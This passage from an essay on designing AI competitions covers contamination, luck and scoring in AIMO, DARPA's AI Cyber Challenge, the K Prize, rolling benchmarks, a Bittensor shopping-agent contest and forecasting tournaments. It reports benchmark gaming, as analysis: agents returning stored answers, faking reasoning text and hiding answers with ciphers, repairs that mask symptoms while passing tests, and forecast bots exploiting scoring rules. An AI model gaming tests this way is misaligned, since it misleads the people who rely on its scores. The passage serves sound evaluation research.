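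Reasoning does not affect the score in this format. *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on recent public maths contests, objects that a model can reach a final answer by spotting a pattern or by brute force. An agent that can run code might calculate the first few cases and guess the general rule without proving it.

The organisers made the questions harder from round to round, but scores still rose:

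| Round | Difficulty | Best score out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Intermediate high-school contests | 29 (winner, Numina) |
| 2025 | National olympiads | 34 (winner, NVIDIA) |
| 2026 | Up to the International Mathematical Olympiad | 46 (top leaderboard score in March) |

Under the first-round terms in XTX Markets' *The Progress Prize*, the top five teams would split $253,952 according to their standing on the private leaderboard. The rest of the $1.05 million pool would go to the first team to score 47 on both the public and private leaderboards, and would roll over if nobody did. Winners also had to publish their code, methods, data and models. The first round drew 1,161 teams, according to ANP's *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina*, and the third drew more than 4,000. By then the prize for reaching 47 had grown to about $1.5 million, but no team has won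 it yet.

The computing limits also changed between the second and third rounds, from five hours on four NVIDIA L4 graphics cards to five hours on one H100, a far more powerful card. Because Kaggle limited entries, teams got little feedback. NVIDIA's *Math Test?* describes a team that worked across time zones and waited each night for a new score. The team finished first on its private score, even though its public score had stopped improving in the last days of the contest.

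### Luck in the third round

Most entries generated many solutions to each question and submitted the most common answer. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that Numina generated 48 solutions per question and NVIDIA 64. NVIDIA also trained its model on 540,000 problems and taught it to choose between solutions. The paper's own entry scored 42 in the third round using eight solutions per question and a freely available model with no further training. By 2026, a team's score seems to have depended mostly on which model it downloaded, which left little to distinguish the leading teams.

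In *Easy to Guess, Hard to Verify*, Nakago (2026) argues that luck then decided the prizes. Nakago, who took part in the round, reports that an open model found the right answer to 47 of the 50 questions at least once in 20 attempts. Agents couldn't score 47 because they had no reliable way to identify the right answers. Voting doesn't help when a wrong answer is more common than the right one. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, more attempts make the vote more likely to pick the wrong answer.

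The timing rules added more randomness. Questions arrived one at a time in random order, and the agent had to divide its five hours without knowing what would come next. An agent that risked quick answers to hard questions had a lower average score but a wider spread. Suppose one agent averages 42 with a standard deviation of 1, and another averages 40 with a standard deviation of 2.5. The first will reach 45 about once in 700 runs, and the second about once in 44. If 200 teams submit the second agent, four or five of them will probably reach 45 and finish ahead of every team that submitted the first.

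Nakago reports that a popular public program had this kind of spread, and that the final ranking differed greatly from the public one. Showing agents all the questions at the start would remove much of the randomness. Nakago also suggests accepting several answers with a confidence level for each, but acknowledges that such changes could complicate the rules or help teams extract information from the leaderboard. Running each finalist several times and averaging the scores would be simpler but would use more computing time.

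### How new are the new questions?

Sculley and colleagues seem to overstate the case when they cite AIMO as a contest whose test data does not resemble the training data. Olympiad questions draw on a fairly stable set of topics and tricks, and *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (2025) explains that NVIDIA's team began by collecting a huge number of maths problems from the internet. Many new questions probably closely resembled some of them. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that NVIDIA has since produced 200 olympiad-level problems, so a developer can also practise on questions that nobody outside the company has seen. This raises the same doubt about the scores as look-alike puzzles did for ARC-AGI-2.

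One way to look for shallow learning is to change a question's numbers and see whether the model still gets it right. Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) do this in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, with AIMO's involvement. They rewrite the solution to each question as a short program that accepts different numbers. For the second-round question about a length, the program takes the three sides of a triangle and calculates the answer in seven steps. Sides of 12, 14 and 4 give a length of 135/97, so the new answer is 135 + 97 = 232.

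They report that such variants can systematically mislead leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini Pro. Some of the original successes may therefore have depended on brittle shortcuts. But their published example also shows how the variants themselves can go wrong:

- The original triangle has sides of 108, 126 and 39, which make one angle exactly twice another. This simplifies the geometry, and most other side lengths would not. A model that fails on a variant may simply have met a harder question.
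- The program considers only fractions with denominators below 1,000. Sides of 100, 110 and 41 meet its stated conditions, but the exact answer has a denominator of 18,471. The program would return a wrong answer, and a model that solved the variant correctly would be marked wrong.

Štefánik and colleagues plan to drop variants that give unclear results. That wouldn't catch a faulty answer key, because a good model would fail consistently and the result would look clear. Someone would need to check the programs separately, for instance by solving a sample of variants by hand.

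In their contest, entrants try to predict from a model's internal activity whether it will still answer a question correctly after such changes. In early trials, two simple methods were right 58% and 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

In June 2026, AIMO Prize (2026) announced a different kind of contest. Experts grade full proofs for six olympiad-style problems, so guessing a correct answer earns no credit. Entrants may build only on the OLMo, SmolLM and Apertus families of models, whose developers publish the training data along with the models. Outsiders can therefore search the data for questions similar to those in the test. The drawbacks are that the test is much smaller and the models are weaker than the best available.

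### Planting flaws in real software

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge tested systems that find and repair security flaws without human help. A 2024 semifinal reduced 42 teams to seven. In the August 2025 final, the seven systems ran for about 143 hours on projects from real open-source programs. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the results in *SoK*, using the organisers' records and the teams' code. Several of these researchers had competed in the final and others had helped to organise it, so they had unusually good access but were not neutral.

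The 48 scored projects contained 63 known flaws of 34 types. Experts wrote most of them by hand, imitating flaws that programmers had fixed in the past. A few others were genuine flaws that the organisers discovered while preparing the projects. A model could have learned about the original of an imitated flaw in training, but not the new version. Systems had to search the whole program in 16 projects and examine a recent change in the other 32. The organisers also gave the systems 13 automated warnings of possible flaws to judge, five of which were false.

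| What a system could submit | Points |
|---|---|
| An input that proves the flaw exists | 1 to 2 |
| A repair that keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| A correct verdict on a warning | 0.5 to 1 |
| A report linking the evidence for one flaw | −7 to 7 |

For the first three, an immediate submission earned the higher figure and a last-minute one the lower. A repair earned more than proof of a flaw because it solves the problem directly. A fully correct linked report could earn the most, because it saves developers the most time in sorting through findings, while any wrong link cost points. *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper on the winning system, explains that the organisers then multiplied a team's total for each project by an accuracy factor. Zhang and colleagues say that 50% accuracy cost a team 6% of its points and 40% accuracy cost it 13%. Both figures fit the formula

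1 − (1 − *r*)⁴,

where *r* is the share of submissions that were correct. This is lenient towards a system that is wrong half the time but severe below that, since 20% accuracy would cost about 41%. Theori, a security company, lost 16 points to these penalties and finished third instead of second.

The organisers used the semifinal to improve the rules. In that round, a system got credit for a repair only if it had also proved that the flaw existed, which penalised systems that were better at repairing flaws than finding them. The organisers dropped this requirement for the final. They also held three unscored rehearsals with separate problems, so teams could fix their software without seeing any of the scored ones.

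### What the final measured

Team Atlanta won the AI Cyber Challenge with 392.8 points. Trail of Bits had 219.4, Theori 210.7 and the last team 9.6. Crashes caused much of this gap. Trail of Bits and Theori kept pace early on and then almost stopped scoring, probably because one very large project filled their disks. Even the winning system silently failed on every project based on one Java program. These failures matter to anyone who wants to use such a system, but they make the scores a poor measure of how well each system could find or repair flaws.

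Zhang and colleagues compared the seven systems with two simple coding agents that had received proof of each flaw. Their breakdown implies that the seven systems together repaired 43 of the 63 flaws (68%). The systems repaired 27 of the 36 flaws that the simple agents could repair, and 16 that the agents could not. The seven systems found 22 flaws that a standard automated testing method had missed and at most all 34 that it had caught, for a total of at most 56 (89%).

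That standard method caught more than half of the flaws on its own, and each simple agent could repair about half. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that used only methods this simple, but ran reliably, would have finished in the top three. Simple methods did well partly by design, because the organisers had made some flaws easy to find to test repairs.

Checking repairs was much harder than checking whole-number answers. *PatchIsland* (2026) notes that the organisers reviewed the submitted repairs by hand after the contest. This was justified, because wrong repairs can pass automatic tests. Zhang and colleagues reviewed repairs that had passed every automatic test from the two simple agents, and found that 38% of one agent's and 46% of the other's were wrong. Some hid the symptom without removing the cause, and others changed what the program did in ways the tests didn't cover.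 Among the more accurate finalists, 16% to 21% of repairs were wrong.

### Planted flaws and natural ones

An organiser who plants flaws knows how many there are to find. Nobody knows how many natural flaws a large program contains, so finding ten of them might be an excellent result or a poor one. But planted flaws can be recognisably artificial. Some of them were deliberate backdoors marked with the word "flag", a label from hacking contests that no ordinary programmer would leave, and a system could repair them by deleting the marked code.

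The size of a change could also reveal whether it contained a planted flaw. Changes with a planted flaw ranged from 163 to 1,407 lines, while the others ranged from about 3,200 to more than a million. A team that noticed this could have concentrated its budget on the small changes. There is no sign that any team did, but the size difference is the same kind of leak as the file timestamps in Kaggle's contest on radio signals. An organiser could prevent it by adding harmless edits to some of the small changes or by planting flaws in large ones too.

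Because the programs were real, the final could also test whether the systems would find natural flaws, and at least eight projects with no planted flaws were included only for this purpose. Across the whole final, the systems found 25 previously unknown natural flaws in ten programs and repaired 12 of them (48%). For planted flaws, they made at least about three repairs for every four flaws they found. The difference suggests that natural flaws were harder to repair, although the two groups may also have differed in the types of flaw they contained. The organisers reported the natural flaws privately to the programs' maintainers so that they could fix them before the details became public.

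AIMO has no equivalent check. Olympiad questions are artificial, and their writers know that each has a neat solution, which nobody can promise in mathematical research. Solving them is therefore weaker evidence of an ability to do research than repairing software in the Cyber Challenge is of an ability to maintain it.

### What the problems cost and what happens to them

Each team in the Cyber Challenge final could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models, or about $2,500 for each of the 53 projects, including five that the organisers did not score. No team used its full allowance, and Zhang and colleagues describe the budgets as hundreds of dollars per challenge. The organisers set generous budgets so that a shortage of computing power wouldn't limit what teams could try. The large budgets also make it hard for a volunteer who maintains a program on one computer to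 adopt the winning systems.

Human work is probably the larger expense for organisers. More than 100 organisations collaborated on the Cyber Challenge over its two years. In the later experiment with simple agents, one of the two, Claude Code, used $120 of model time across all 63 flaws, and people then needed a week to review the 53 repairs that passed the automatic tests. For maths, *MathArena* points out that the makers of Humanity's Last Exam offered a $500,000 prize pool to attract questions. That is roughly $200 for each of the about 2,500 questions in the final test, not counting review. *MathArena* considers such costs prohibitive and also objects that outsiders can't verify results on private questions.

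Publishing the problems answers the objection about verification, but they can then no longer serve as held-out tests. DARPA is releasing the Cyber Challenge projects together with the finalists' systems. Researchers can now study both, as Zhang and colleagues did, but the planted flaws will gradually enter training data.

AIMO has released some questions under an open licence and withheld others. Štefánik and colleagues use 30 unpublished problems from the organisers of AIMO's third round as their hidden test set, and run entries offline on their own servers. This reuses expensive questions without publishing them. But their contest shows teams their results on those 30 problems in real time, so they must rely on limits on entries to prevent adaptive overfitting. Splitting the problems between a public and a private leaderboard, as Kaggle does, would avoid most of that risk.

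## The Konwinski Prize and rolling contests: problems collected after entries close

Programmers report new bugs on GitHub every day, so an organiser can get unseen problems by waiting, without paying anyone to write them. The Konwinski Prize, or K Prize, did this in 2025 by closing entries before collecting its test problems. Other tests add new problems every week or month, and some contests never close. All of these approaches depend on agents not having seen the new problems before, which is usually true but not guaranteed.

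### How the K Prize worked

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks and the AI search company Perplexity, wondered how SWE-bench scores would change if its test problems weren't public. Konwinski (2024), in *konwinski prize*, announced a contest to find out:

1. Teams submitted bug-repair agents to Kaggle by 12 March 2025, using only open-source code and open-weight models.
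2. Kaggle froze the agents, so nobody could change them.
3. Over about three months, the organisers collected new GitHub issues with an adapted version of SWE-bench's method.
4. Kaggle ran the frozen agents on those issues without internet access.

Collecting problems after entries close protects a test better than secrecy does. The organisers couldn't leak the issues before the deadline because the issues didn't exist yet. A leak after the deadline wouldn't have helped, because nobody could change their agent by then. Teams could see a Kaggle leaderboard while entries were open, but overfitting to it wouldn't have improved their results on issues from later months.

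Freezing an agent works only if the organiser has a complete copy of it, because a company can change a model on its own servers without anyone noticing. Konwinski required open models out of enthusiasm for open-source work, but the rule also made the freeze possible.

The first team to solve 90% of the issues would receive $1 million of Konwinski's own money, and the best entry would receive at least $50,000 whatever its score (Albergotti, 2024, *Databricks co-founder offers $1 million prize to solve AI coding problems*).

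The contest deducted points for wrong fixes and let agents skip issues. This makes sense, because a programmer has to spend time reading every proposed fix. Suppose a correct fix earns one point and a wrong one loses *λ* points. An agent whose fix has a chance *p* of being right should submit it only if

*p* − *λ*(1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > *λ*/(1 + *λ*).

When *λ* is 1, a wrong fix cancels out a correct one, so the agent should submit only fixes that are more likely than not to be right. An agent that can repair 24 of 120 issues would score 24 − 96 = −72 if it attempted them all. If it submitted only its 11 most promising fixes and 9 were right, it would score 9 − 2 = 7.

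### What the winning score means

Konwinski (2025), in *K Prize round one closed; what's next*, counted 616 teams and promised the first winners for 11 June, but the results came in late July. ITC.ua's *The winner of the world's first vibecoding tournament solved only 7.5%* quotes Konwinski's post announcing that Eduardo Rocha de Andrade, a developer working alone in Brazil, had won $50,000 for correctly fixing 9 of 120 issues. The 7.5% in press accounts is therefore the correct share of issues fixed, before any deduction for wrong fixes.

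On a test of 120 issues, the margin of error for that score runs from about 4% to 14%. CLIST, a website that tracks programming contests, lists a score of 0.00 for an entrant in 13th place, so most teams apparently did no better than an agent that skipped every issue.

ITC.ua contrasts the 7.5% score with the best SWE-bench scores at the time, 75% on the Verified version and 34% on the full one. Digital Watch's *New benchmark exposes limits of current AI tools* describes the low results as a "necessary wake-up call", and Konwinski called a score below 10% a "reality check". But contamination is only one of many possible reasons for the gap in scores.

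The K Prize excluded the strongest commercial models, and Konwinski acknowledged that the results would have been different if the big companies had entered them. Each agent had to run on four mid-range graphics cards and had only a few minutes per issue. The penalty for wrong fixes discouraged agents from attempting issues they might have solved, whereas SWE-bench does not penalize failed attempts.

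The press also compared K Prize agents that were four months old with July's best scores, and the top score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 55% to 75% since December. The choice of issues probably matters a great deal too, since scores on the two SWE-bench versions differ by 41 points.

Someone could make a fairer comparison by running the winning agent on old SWE-bench issues with the same hardware, time limit and scoring rule. Any remaining gap in scores would come from exposure to the old issues, from a difference in difficulty, or from chance. The comparison still wouldn't be much evidence about AI in late 2026, because the agent dates from early 2025.

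In March 2025, Konwinski said a next phase was under way and the $1 million offer still stood, but no second round seems to have followed. This is unfortunate, because OpenAI has since dropped SWE-bench Verified over contamination, and repeated rounds could have shown how quickly open agents were improving.

Kaggle also scored entries on data from after the deadline in the WSDM Cup, as Sculley and colleagues describe. Entrants built programs to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, and Kaggle tested them on conversations that took place after entries closed. Waiting until then to collect data suits a source like this, which produces plenty of new examples with the correct answers attached.

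### Tests refreshed by date

Four months is a long wait in a field that changes so quickly. A test refreshed by date avoids the wait. The organiser records when each problem appeared and scores a model on problems that appeared after its training data ended.

LiveCodeBench collects new problems from programming contests. SWE-rebench, from the cloud computing company Nebius, uses recent GitHub issues. LiveBench adds questions every week from sources such as news articles and research papers, and keeps the latest ones unpublished.

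Rolling contests offer weaker protection than the K Prize because many of their problems, or the material behind them, are already public by the time of testing. An agent with web access may find the answer, and its builders may have tuned the harness on the same problems. But the organiser can test closed models and publish older problems for others to check. Sculley and colleagues also warn that these tests are expensive to maintain, that changing the problems can change the standard for success, and that many fields don't produce suitable problems regularly.

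*TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026) applies the idea to data science. It compares ten open-weight models on four Kaggle competitions, the earliest from late October 2025, after the models' training cutoffs. The agents work offline for up to 4, 10 or 20 minutes, and the harness then scores their predictions on hidden data. The set of competitions is fixed, so the test will become outdated as models with later training cutoffs appear. But running all of it cost only about $10, so it would be cheap to repeat with newer competitions.

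TML-bench also shows how uncertain a cutoff can be. Pinchuk took the cutoff dates from the developers' public documents, which leave two possibilities for Devstral 2, October 2023 and February 2024. A more serious problem is that the dates cover only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Five of the ten models came out in December 2025, after the first competition had started, and their developers could have used newer data in later stages.

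The overall winner, MiniMax-M2.1, is one of those five. Its lead is probably genuine, because it also did best on a competition whose label in Kaggle's monthly series suggests a date of January 2026, after all ten models had come out. The release date is a safer boundary than the stated cutoff for a model that anyone can download, but it is less useful for a closed model, which the developer can update after release.

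### Measuring the drop on newer problems

A model may score lower on newer problems because they are harder or because it trained on the older ones, which is called contamination. LiveCodeBench reported an early case in which contamination was the probable cause. A DeepSeek coding model did much worse on problems that the website LeetCode published after about August 2023, but its results on problems from AtCoder, another site, stayed fairly steady.

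With only one source of problems, an organiser can compare two models that have different cutoffs. Here is an invented example:

| Model | Training cutoff | Score on issues from February to May | Score on issues from July to October | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | January | 50% | 45% | 5 |
| B | June | 62% | 50% | 12 |

Model A can't have trained on any of these issues, so its 5-point drop suggests that the later ones are harder. Model B could have trained on the earlier issues, and its score drops by 7 points more, a rough estimate of how much exposure raised its score on them. Some of that gain may be legitimate, because a model with newer training data also learns about new versions of the software it has to repair.

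The comparison needs many problems. If a model solves about 60% of the issues in each of two batches of 50, chance alone can produce a difference of up to 19 points between them. With 500 issues in each batch, that difference shrinks to about 6 points. A monthly test with a few dozen new problems can therefore reveal only very large drops, unless the organiser combines several months.

A recent result on new problems shows no obvious drop in score. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes a system built on NVIDIA's Nemotron models and tested during the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. The system had the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the contestants. It scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best human scored 498.27. An earlier version had scored 502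 on the 2025 problems.

This shows that a system can outscore every human contestant on problems it can't have trained on. It doesn't rule out that exposure raised the score on the 2025 problems, because the team adapted the system before the 2026 contest.

The olympiad's difficulty can also change from year to year. The gold-medal cutoff fell from 438.3 in 2025 to 361.12 in 2026, probably because the problems were harder. Anyone who runs agents on these problems can use the human results to adjust for such changes. A collection of GitHub issues has no comparable human results, because different people fix different issues and nobody attempts them all under the same conditions.

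### A contest that never closes

Bittensor is a network that pays participants in its own cryptocurrency, and some of its contests for agents run indefinitely. Independent operators called validators score the agents, and the best agent earns newly issued tokens. Schilbe's *How We Stop Miners From Abusing Our Incentive Mechanism* describes one of these contests, which ORO runs for agents that shop online. It gives the organiser's own view and includes few figures.

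Within weeks, agents that did no shopping dominated the leaderboard. They recognised the public test questions and returned product numbers that their builders had stored in the code, which earned scores above 90%. Some wrote only "Processing" where they were supposed to explain their reasoning. When ORO began scanning the code for stored answers, entrants disguised them with simple ciphers.

Copying is another problem, because every agent's code is public and anyone can resubmit the leader's work. ORO uses hashes to detect resubmissions, but an ordinary hash catches only exact copies. If nine people each make a trivial change to the winning agent and enter it, the original author has a one-in-ten chance of winning the next race, which gives people less reason to build anything new.

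ORO now runs a daily cycle:

1. For 24 hours, agents attempt the public problems. To qualify, an agent must reach about 90% of the previous race winner's score.
2. The qualifiers race on hidden problems of the same types, with different requests, products and constraints.
3. A language model reads each agent's reasoning and lowers the score if there is little sign of real work.
4. The agent with the highest score wins, and the next qualifying round opens.

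Schilbe reports that in the first three races, agents that did well in qualifying also did well on the hidden problems. This result is less impressive because ORO removed agents with stored answers during the races, and the agents that remained were the ones most likely to do equally well on both sets.

Hidden problems should defeat stored answers, but luck may decide many of the contests. Schilbe gives an example with 30 hidden problems. If ten agents can each solve 55% of such problems, the best will score about 69% on average. The next qualifying bar would then be about 62%, and an agent that solves 55% of the public problems on average would clear it only about one time in four. An agent with stored answers, the kind that hidden problems are supposed to catch, would clear it every time.

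Ranking agents by their results over ten races would reduce the standard error from about 9 points to 3. ORO could also require a newcomer to beat the current leader by a clear margin, as in the Ladder, so that a lightly edited copy would rarely win the prize by luck. Publishing code after a delay would also help, but it would conflict with ORO's commitment to open source.

The model that judges reasoning is a weaker defence, because entrants control the text it reads. An agent can look up a stored answer and then write a convincing account of comparing prices. An efficient agent that gives short explanations may lose points for correct work.

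At thirty problems a day, a daily race also needs about 11,000 a year, far more than an organiser could commission from experts. ORO uses synthetic tasks, which are cheap to produce, but entrants could generate similar ones to practise on, as NVARC did for ARC-AGI-2.

### New problems with old answers

A problem collected after entries close may have a solution that existed before then. When a widely used software library renames a function, programs that depend on it may break in the same way, and their users may report the fault months apart. An agent that has learned the fix from one project can apply it to the next. This is a useful skill, but it doesn't show that the agent could have worked out the fix itself. Users may also report a bug that programmers have already fixed in a development version.

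Data competitions have the same weakness. In one of the four TML-bench competitions, the task is to predict which customers will leave a bank, a common exercise in data science courses. The customer records may be new, but a model has probably been trained on many solutions to the same kind of task. Two of the other three come from Kaggle's monthly Playground contests, whose data Kaggle generates from existing public datasets.

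An organiser can look for these cases by searching older code and datasets for close matches to each new problem. The organiser should record both when the problem was posted and when its solution first appeared.

Entrants can also create new problems themselves. A team could find bugs in popular projects before the deadline, teach its agent the fixes, and report the bugs after entries close. The organisers would probably choose few of them, but the K Prize winner fixed only nine issues, so even three planted ones could have changed the result. The organisers could reduce this risk by choosing the projects at random after the deadline and leaving out issues or fixes from anyone connected with a team, though new or anonymous accounts would still be hard to trace.

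## Forecasting tournaments: questions whose answers do not exist yet

A bug reported after a contest closes may already have a fix in another project. A question about the future usually avoids this problem, because nobody knows the answer when the agent replies. In a forecasting tournament, agents answer questions such as how many cars Tesla will deliver this quarter, and the organiser scores the answers once the result is known.

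Forecasting questions are the strictest kind of held-out problem. Their answers aren't in the training data or the organiser's files, so nobody can leak them. The organiser can therefore publish the questions and accept models that run on their owners' servers. Agents can also browse the live web without search-time contamination, because they can find evidence there but not the answers.

*FutureX* (2025), which introduces a forecasting test led by ByteDance, calls this design "contamination-impossible". The answers cannot be in a model's training data, but some may already exist in private. In August 2026, one FutureX question was about Walmart's exact revenue in a quarter that had already ended, so people inside the company could have known the figure.

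The deadline also has to come before the answer. *Futurex Online*, which lists each week's questions, gives the deadline for that round as midnight on 19 August, China time. According to the rules, all the events end after the deadline, but at least a dozen questions had resolution times earlier that day. One asked for the UK's July inflation rate, due about ten hours before entries closed. Unless the organisers left these questions out of the scores, an entrant could wait and look up the answers.

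### Protein functions discovered after the deadline

CAFA 5, a 2023 contest on Kaggle, applied the same principle to biology. Entrants predicted the functions of a large number of proteins, choosing from a standard list. After entries closed, the organisers waited several months while laboratories published new experiments, then scored the predictions on the proteins whose functions those experiments had revealed.

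The method gave the organisers new laboratory results without paying for the experiments. But a laboratory may publish a finding months before anyone adds it to the database that supplies the answers, so a program that reads research papers could find some answers before the deadline. Biologists also choose which proteins to study, so the scored proteins were not a random sample. And if nobody had yet tested a protein for some function, a correct prediction of that function could count as wrong.

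### Scoring a probability

Most forecasting tournaments ask for probabilities. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (1/*n*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)².

Lower scores are better. Suppose an agent gives an 80% chance to an event that happens and a 30% chance to one that doesn't. Its score is

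[(0.8 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)²] / 2 = (0.04 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.065.

An agent that always answers 50% scores 0.25. Under this rule, an agent gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it believes. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, an agent that answers 70% has an expected score of 0.21, while one that answers 90% has an expected score of 0.25, the same as always answering 50%.

### Metaculus, ForecastBench and FutureX

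Three open tournaments for forecasting agents use different questions and scoring rules. Metaculus is a forecasting website, and the Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench.

| | Metaculus | ForecastBench | FutureX |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Questions** | About 300 a season on news, politics, science and business | Half from prediction websites, half generated from databases | Collected semi-automatically from 195 websites |
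| **Refresh** | A new season every four months | Regular rounds of 500 questions | Weekly |
| **Human comparison** | Ten professionals, on a third of the questions | The public and expert forecasters, in 2024 | Wall Street analysts, on financial questions |
| **Scoring** | Logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome | Brier score, adjusted for difficulty | Four levels of difficulty, with weights of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% |

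Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* covers a season with 173 AI agents (bots) and 297 scored questions. Each question was open to bots for only 90 minutes. Ten professional forecasters had three days to answer each of 99 questions, and the bots could not see their forecasts. Metaculus chose the ten best bots using only the other questions, then compared their combined forecasts with the professionals' on the shared 99. This avoids selecting bots for their luck on those 99 questions.

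The bot team's score on a question is

100 × ln(*p*_bots / *p*_Pros),

where each *p* is the probability that the team gave to what actually happened. The average was −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025, roughly what the bots would get by giving 65% to outcomes to which the Pros gave 80%. It rose to −1.25 in spring 2026. In the summer season it was −0.26, as Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported on 1 December. That corresponds to 79.8% against 80%, far too small a difference to show that the Pros were better. Individually, however, four of the ten Pros still beat every bot.

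The paper *ForecastBench* (2024) compared language models with the public and with superforecasters, people who had done consistently well in earlier tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, also did slightly better than the superforecasters on the questions taken from prediction websites. In August it scored 76.6 on those questions and they scored 75.6, on a scale where always answering 50% scores about 50 and perfect foresight scores 100.

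However, the superforecasters had answered a single set of questions in July 2024, and the Institute compared them with newer systems by adjusting for each set's difficulty. It acknowledged that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that after one new round, the comparison would start to become less reliable again. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is sound. The Metaculus comparison is better evidence of near parity, because people and bots answer the same questions at the same time.

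The easiest questions in FutureX offer a few choices, such as whether a pole-vaulter will clear a certain height. The hardest ask for volatile quantities and count for 40% of the score, according to *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026). One such question in August 2026 asked for the exact number of runs in a baseball game. Even an excellent forecaster would rarely get that right, so luck probably affects this part of the score more than the rest.

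### Copying the market and gaming the score

An agent can forecast well by copying other people's forecasts. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from sites such as Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. Each of these questions includes the market price or crowd forecast from ten days before forecasts are due.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analysed 423,396 of these forecasts. An agent that submitted the price unchanged would score about 70.9. ForecastBench's own test models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so nearly all their apparent skill came from the price. They would have scored higher by copying it. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price. After a correction for running so many tests, none did significantly better, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close.

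ForecastBench therefore subtracts the market's Brier score from the agent's. If the market gives 60% to an event that happens and the agent gives 70%, the adjusted score is 0.09 − 0.16 = −0.07, and a negative number means the agent beat the market. The market price comes from the day forecasts are due, so an agent that copies the older price will usually do slightly worse than zero. This is a sensible way to measure what the agent adds, but the published scale doesn't show the zero point. Dominus proposes marking the copying agent's score on the leaderboard so that readers can see who has beaten it.

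A forecast close to the market price doesn't prove that the agent copied the price, because a good independent forecaster would often reach a similar number. Metaculus makes copying harder by hiding the Pros' forecasts and closing questions quickly, although bots may still find betting prices for similar events elsewhere.

Agents can also exploit the scoring rule without knowing the answer. Some Metaculus questions had whole-number answers, such as how many aircraft Airbus would deliver, but the system treated them as continuous. Some builders put all the probability in narrow spikes at the whole numbers, which raised their scores without making their forecasts more accurate. Metaculus responded by converting those questions to a format that allows only whole numbers.

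### Related questions and surprising events

Questions about related events provide less evidence than their number suggests. The August list for FutureX asked for a chip maker's exact revenue and also whether its earnings per share would reach $3. One strong quarter could decide both. If an agent's scores on *n* questions all have a correlation of *ρ* with one another, they are worth only about

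*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent questions. Ten questions with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth fewer than two. Metaculus gives some related questions less weight. In spring 2026 this hardly affected the result: without the weights, the same ten bots would have led, with eighth and tenth place swapped.

A few surprises can also decide a ranking, especially with logarithmic scoring, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. Suppose ten unrelated events each have a 95% chance of happening. One agent correctly answers 95% every time, and another answers 90%. When an event happens, the first agent gains 5.4 points on the second, but when one doesn't, it loses 69. A single surprise therefore costs it the contest, and the chance of at least one is

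1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

With 100 such questions, the better agent would still lose about 13% of the time. Similarly, in the spring results, Metaculus found that the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, yet the average scores were nearly equal because many of the bots' wins were larger.

Asking more questions and publishing margins of error both help. The top ten bots in spring averaged between 13.2 and 18.9 points per question, but their confidence intervals were typically about 8.5 points wide. So although Metaculus awarded the prizes by total score, it said that none of the ten was clearly better than the rest.

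The answer key can also fail. Until a question resolves, the organiser can check only the rules for deciding its answer, and those rules may not cover what happens. Metaculus cancelled 30 of that season's 327 questions.

### Waiting for results

ForecastBench waits 50 days before adding a new system to its main leaderboard. It publishes preliminary rankings after about ten days, but these cover only the questions generated from databases. Metaculus runs MiniBench, a fortnightly contest with automatically written and resolved questions, and expects its results to be slightly less reliable than those of the main tournament. FutureX results are due within two days of the week's last event.

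Faster contests can test only short-range forecasts. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that most of the benchmark's resolved questions were also short-range. An agent that predicts next week's share prices well may be much worse at predicting an election two years away.

Scores from long contests are also harder to interpret when builders can change their agents along the way, as Metaculus allows. The season's score then combines results from different versions, and nobody can be sure how well the last one would have done on the earlier questions. Metaculus keeps its own bots unchanged all season, which makes them better for comparing models.

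### Why past questions reopen the leak

Builders who don't want to wait can test an agent on past questions by telling it to pretend that today is, say, 1 March 2025. This produces thousands of results at once, but the answers now exist and can leak in several ways:

- The model may have learned the outcome in training, and giving it a false date doesn't make it forget.
- A web search may return later articles. Even a page dated before the event may contain later updates.
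- Someone who writes questions afterwards may choose events because of how they turned out, which makes surprising outcomes more common than they would be in a live tournament.

*FutureX* argues that live testing is probably the only sound method, because even a search engine's ranking of old pages can reflect later events.

A modest leak of answers could make an agent appear to forecast as well as superforecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites Brier scores from October 2025 of 0.101 for GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for superforecasters. If the model had found the answers to a fifth of the questions and done as well as before on the rest, its score would have been 0.8 × 0.101 ≈ 0.081.

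One precaution is to replace the live web with saved pages, as the company FutureSearch does for a test with 2,386 past questions. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) describes another system, FutureSim, that releases old news in chronological order. The saved pages must date from before the outcome, and the questions must have been resolved after the model was last trained.

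Builders can instead get feedback from live questions soon after they resolve. In *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents*, researchers gave self-improving agents the results of the previous week's FutureX questions, froze what the agents had learned, and then scored the agents on the next set.

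## What the designs share, where they differ, and how to build a competition from them

Organisers of forecasting tournaments can publish their questions, but most other organisers have to hide something. They differ in what they hide and for how long. The last column of this table gives each design's main remaining weakness.

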